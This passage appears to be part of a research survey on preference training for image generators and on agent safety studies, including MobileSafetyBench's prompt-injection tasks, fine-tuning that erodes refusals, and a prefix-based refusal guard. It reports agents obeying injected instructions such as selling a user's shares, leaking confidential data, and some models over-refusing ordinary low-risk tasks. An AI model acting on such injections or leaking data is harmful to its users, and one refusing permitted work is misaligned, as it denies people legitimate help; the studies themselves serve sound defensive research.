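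FiFA reduces computation but not human effort, because PickScore was trained on the whole collection. FiFA also selects pairs with a clear preference, whereas PEBBLE selected uncertain ones. The likely reason is that PEBBLE chose which questions to ask a teacher that made no mistakes, while Yang and colleagues chose among answers a crowd had already given, where close calls are often noise.

Lee's 2023 paper called for more nuanced judgements than good or bad. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), which Lee co-wrote, reported that detailed feedback can produce worse models for the same budget in some settings, though it helped in controlled tests where the relevant attributes were known. Simple labels have remained useful. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues trained generators directly on likes and dislikes of single images, without pairs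 or a reward model.

### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Developers now routinely train generators on preferences or rewards after the main training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and the video model Wan among those trained with human-feedback methods or DPO. Another survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), lists Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image among those trained with Flow-GRPO, which still treats denoising as a series of decisions, as DPOK did.

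Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, designed the method for flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models in which the starting noise completely determines the picture. Reinforcement learning needs variation to learn from, so they add randomness at each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. They then generate a group of images for each prompt and compare each reward with the group's average:

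$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

For the three images with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the advantages are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Reward-weighted training would have imitated all three, whereas Flow-GRPO moves away from the worst. On GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95%, and it beat both reward-weighted training and a form of DPO by a wide margin. The reward came from an object detector, not from human judgements. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) uses no outside judge and instead rewards the generator for accurately recovering noise added to its own images.

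Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained longer with the penalty could match the reward of one trained without it while keeping its image quality. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty mostly slowed training, and that models with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. Liu and colleagues have the firmer evidence for their own setting, since they checked four quality measures, while Liang and colleagues judged this by the look of the images. Liang and colleagues had more success combining rewards. Adding a human-preference score to GenEval restored missing backgrounds and delayed the shortcuts, but the shortcuts still returned with long enough training.

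In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) partly explain why picking the best images did nearly as well as fine-tuning in 2023. They compared training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO to picking the best images from the unmodified model, using the same automatic judge for both. On five of GenEval's six skills, including counting and colours, picking the best of eight images recovered about 90% of the gain from training. The original model could usually produce a correct image within a few tries, and training mainly made it do so more reliably. Lee and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since they had worked on counts, colours and backgrounds, although they used a different model and training method.

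Spatial relations were the exception. The original model placed objects correctly in 16% of its images and the trained model in 94%. Even with 128 tries, the original did worse than the trained model did with one. The trained model also succeeded 93% of the time on 31 prompts that the original never solved in 32 tries, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". For spatial relations, at least, these results support the 2023 argument by Fan and colleagues that learning from newly generated images could take a generator beyond what its original version produces.

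## Checking feedback and safeguarding models and agents at KAIST, 2024–2026

FiFA, the image-data filter, scored human preferences with a reward model trained on the same crowd's answers, so it could miss a bias that many people in the crowd shared. Feedback on language models has at least two such biases, because some people prefer longer or more flattering answers even when they are no better. A reward model trained on their choices will overrate length and flattery. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual labels responsible.

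### Tracing a reward model's errors to its labels

The method needs a small set of comparisons that someone trusts. For each training label, it estimates how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence}_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on label *i*, which shows how to change the model's parameters to fit that label better or worse, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Without *H*, the formula would only compare the two gradients. A label has negative influence and is helpful if fitting it also improves the fit to the trusted set, but has positive influence and is suspect if fitting it makes the trusted fit worse.

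For a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, each gradient has 42 million entries even when training updates only a small set of added parameters, and *H* would have that number squared. Min and colleagues used an existing approximation that needs only products between gradients, and they compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving those products. For 100,000 labels, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds. Without compression, the approximation took 28.8 hours.

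To test the method, they took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped either 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer answer or 4.2% to favour the more flattering one. A randomly chosen biased label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for other scoring methods. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the figure fell to 62%.

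The method also found errors in the original labels. Human annotators checked the 100 labels that looked most suspect for length bias and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. They judged 13 of 100 random labels wrong. The scores are therefore a good guide to which labels to recheck, but deleting or flipping every suspect label would also remove or corrupt many correct ones. The choice of trusted set also affects which labels the method suspects. In the trusted set for length bias, the preferred answers were all short, so the method was bound to suspect labels that favoured long ones. The annotators' check is valuable because it tested whether those labels were actually wrong.

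A second experiment used the influence scores to correct a labeller's judgements. A simulated expert and a simulated novice rated answers on the same four qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Adjusting the novice's weights according to the scores raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Nobody has yet shown that real labellers could learn from such scores.

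### Protecting photographs from malicious edits

Some image generators can keep one part of a photograph, such as a face, and redraw the rest, for example to show a celebrity under arrest. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds faint noise to a photograph to disrupt the generator's first denoising step, when it already reproduces the face. Because the attacker chooses which area to keep, the method computes the noise using many slightly different outlines of that area. In a human comparison covering 2,100 edits, DiffusionGuard's win rate was about 17 points higher than that of PhotoGuard, an earlier defence. It also remained more effective after JPEG compression, which weakens PhotoGuard, according to *GuardDoor* (2025). Choi and colleagues acknowledge that skilled attackers may still bypass DiffusionGuard.

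### Testing agents on a simulated phone

A language-model agent acts through tools such as a browser or a phone, so its mistakes can do harm directly. Lee also co-authored *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025), about the threat from attackers using language models with web access.

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on Android emulators, programs that imitate phones. At each step, the agent receives an image of the screen and a text description of its buttons and fields. It can tap, swipe, type, refuse to continue or ask for the user's consent. The version for the 2026 AAAI conference has 250 tasks across 13 apps, including ones for messaging, banking and stock trading. One co-author is Bradley Knox, who proposed regret as an account of human preferences.

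The benchmark has 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk everyday tasks, sorted by human ratings of the possible harm. In one pair of tasks, the user asks the agent to share an image by Bluetooth. The image is harmless in the low-risk version and shows credit card details in the high-risk one. Another 50 tasks involve indirect prompt injection, in which a message or post on the phone contains an attacker's instruction, such as to sell the user's shares.

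A program scores each run from the agent's actions and the phone's settings, files and app databases. It records whether the agent completed the task and whether it refused or asked for consent. An ideal agent would complete the low-risk tasks and stop at the high-risk ones. With only high-risk tasks, an agent that refuses everything or can't find the right button would look safe.

Lee and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, mostly with a prompt that made the agent write down safety concerns before acting. GPT-4o completed 82% of the low-risk tasks, but it also completed 60% of the high-risk ones and refused only 31% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 73% of the low-risk tasks and refused 64% of the high-risk ones. Phi-4 refused 67% of the high-risk tasks, but it also refused 73% of the low-risk ones and completed just 3% of them. GPT-5 had the best balance, but no agent refused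 more than 70% of the high-risk tasks. Prompt injection was harder still, with GPT-4o withstanding 3 of the 50 attacks, Gemini 1.5 Pro 8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15. Newer models may behave differently.

Agents often failed to handle risks safely even when the same models could recognise them. GPT-4o identified the risk in 92% of tasks when Lee and colleagues showed it the risky content by itself and asked about it, but it handled only 36% safely as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse as an agent, scoring 66% compared with 92% when asked directly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well both ways. The safety prompt raised GPT-4o's refusals on high-risk tasks from 6% to 36% and barely changed its success on low-risk ones.

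These results don't necessarily carry over to other kinds of risk. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them consistently. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means they are identical. Some disagreement is natural, since the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk.

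### Drawing the consequences before acting

If a model can recognise a danger but ignores it when acting, it may help to make the model work out the consequences first. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have the agent draw a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows the agent's possible actions, outside factors such as the contents of a message, and outcomes such as "task completed" or "privacy violated". Arrows show which of these affect which. The method, CIP, works as follows:

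1. The language model builds a diagram from the user's request and the list of available actions. A program checks it for structural errors, such as loops.
2. The system adds the diagram to the prompt as text. Before acting, the model has to find its current step in the diagram and consider what each action would lead to.
3. After each action, the model can update the diagram with what it has just learned.

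In one task, the user asks the agent to share the latest text message, which contains a verification code. With the earlier safety prompt, GPT-4o wrote that it should not share sensitive information but then shared the message. With CIP, it asked for the user's consent.

On an earlier version of MobileSafetyBench, GPT-4o refused 28 of the 35 high-risk tasks (80%) with CIP, compared with about 9 (26%) with the safety prompt. It also withstood 7 of 10 prompt injections, compared with 1. The gains were smaller on RedCode-Exec, which tests whether agents will run dangerous code. GPT-4o's refusals rose from 31% to 47%, and its attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks it carried out, fell from 54% to 42%.

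The updates in step 3 mattered most when the danger appeared partway through a task. Without them, GPT-4o's refusal rate on the phone tasks fell from 80% to 37%. The rate hardly changed on RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible in the original request. Hahm and colleagues report that CIP roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also lowered GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rates on low-risk phone tasks by up to 14 percentage points, mainly because the models asked for consent before reading messages. The diagram's reliability also depends on the model that draws it. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes added incorrect nodes in response to an attacker's instructions, and with CIP it withstood only 1 of 10 injections.

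### Harmless training, more harmful agents

Developers often turn a language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on recordings of successful tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025), the recordings contained only harmless tasks, but the models became more likely to carry out harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on web tasks and, separately, on coding tasks. They measured each web agent's skill on 165 ordinary tasks and its safety on 63 harmful ones from WebDojo, their own set of mock websites. The harmful tasks included buying illegal goods and posting abuse.

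| Model, before → after fine-tuning | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

The rise in harmful tasks completed could mean that fine-tuning made the agents more willing to do harm, or that it made them better at finishing any task. Llama clearly became more willing, since its refusals fell from 20 of the 63 tasks to 5. But refusals rose from 2 to 3 for GLM and from 2 to 8 for Qwen. These two models had hardly refused anything before fine-tuning, so greater skill probably explains much of the increase in harmful tasks they completed.

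The coding results are stronger evidence of a loss of safety. Refusals fell in all five models tested, though only from 40% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusals fell from 20% to 3%, and its attack success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Llama's attack success rate rose from 43% to 66% while its success on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8%, so better general skill is less likely to explain that rise. However, the ordinary tasks took place in a simulated household, so success on them is a rough guide to how well an agent can run dangerous code.

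### Choosing an agent's first words

Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model was much more likely to start its answer by carrying out the task. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so its first few words strongly affect the rest of the answer. Hahm and colleagues therefore tried starting every answer from the fine-tuned Llama with "I can't".

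On WebDojo, refusals rose from 0% to 100% and attack success fell from 76.2% to 0%. But success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%, and on the household tasks from 84.3% to 46.8%. A fixed "I can't" pushes the model towards refusal whatever the request. It was also less effective against dangerous code, where attack success fell only from 63.4% to 48.1%.

The starting figures in this test don't match the main comparison, where the fine-tuned Llama had 61.9% attack success and 7.9% refusals on WebDojo. Hahm and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The two attack success rates correspond to 48 and 39 of 63 tasks, and the agents ran without deliberate randomness. A different training run or prompt might be responsible. Both rates are far above the 23.8% from before fine-tuning, so the main finding stands, but small differences between methods deserve little weight.

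Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that leads the agent to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. For the web agents, GPT-4o wrote five candidate openings in each of 20 rounds. The researchers tried each candidate on seven harmless and seven harmful tasks, then scored it by adding the share of harmless tasks the agent did not refuse to the share of harmful tasks it refused. An opening that got 6 of 7 harmless tasks and 5 of 7 harmful ones right would score 0.86 + 0.71 = 1.57 out of 2. Once the best score reached 1.5, the researchers gave GPT-4o the top openings as examples for the next round.

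The opening chosen for Llama's web agent states that the agent will help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful or unethical ones. It begins with a "#", so the agent treats it as a comment in its code. Unlike "I can't", this opening lets the model decide whether to help or refuse.

On average, PING raised refusals of harmful requests by 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 1.8 points in both. The results varied widely. With PING, Llama refused 79.4% of harmful web tasks but only 35.6% of harmful coding tasks. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, raised the coding figure to 39.1%.

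The search rewarded openings that led to phrases such as "I cannot", and the researchers counted refusals on WebDojo by looking for similar phrases, so an agent could score well by writing a refusal and then carrying out the task. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it measures whether the agent completed the harmful task. Llama's attack success rate on WebDojo fell from 61.9% to 9.5% with PING, so most of the improvement there was real.

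Hahm and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity to find out why the opening works. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by that activity. In the fine-tuned Llama, the average score across a harmful request was 6.1, with positive scores meaning harmful, but at the last token before the answer it was −4.9. PING raised the score at that point to 2.3. Fine-tuning apparently left the model able to recognise harm but weakened the link between recognising it and refusing. The phrase's placement also matters, since Llama refused only 14.3% of harmful web tasks when the researchers searched for a similar phrase to add to the user's request instead.

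### Does safety training last?

Two studies from 2026 complicate the picture. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, first trained four models to act safely and then trained them to be helpful. About 84% of the safety gain survived, according to this measure:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}_{\text{safe, then helpful}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpful only}}}{\text{safety}_{\text{safe only}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpful only}}}$$

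For example, suppose a model scores 1.0 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone and 2.26 after both in sequence. It has kept 1.26 of a possible 1.5 points, or 84%.

Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model doesn't explain why Plaut's result differs from the KAIST one. But most of Plaut's tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, such as raising a patient's medication when the user hasn't given the new dose. The safe response is usually to check or ask, whereas the KAIST agents were supposed to refuse. Plaut also trained agents differently, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse attempts, while Hahm and colleagues trained theirs to imitate successful attempts.

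The safety training may matter most. Plaut's models had just learned safe behaviour on the same kind of agent task, while the KAIST models relied on whatever safety training their developers had given them. Developers' training didn't help much in Plaut's tests either, since all four models behaved unsafely before the extra training. The two results may therefore be compatible, and safety may last better when a model has learned it as an agent. However, Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much. Plaut also found that safer models were generally less helpful across all the training schemes, including training on both goals at once.

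Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found that the source of the training data also matters. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of about 1,000 recorded agent tasks, most of them written by other AI models. The test put the agent in a scenario where it could leak confidential information, and measured how often it did:

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
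| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Tasks with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same tasks with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless tasks written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, so something else in those recordings must have affected the model. Dixit doesn't identify what it was. All the harmless data increased leaking too, which supports the KAIST finding that harmless agent training can reduce safety, but the size of the increase depended heavily on who or what had produced the data. The test also differed from WebDojo in that nobody asked the agent to leak anything. Dixit tested only one model, with 1,000 runs of a single prompt, but the results point to a gap in the KAIST experiments. Hahm and colleagues used one training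 set for web tasks and one for coding, so other harmless recordings might have reduced safety more, or much less.
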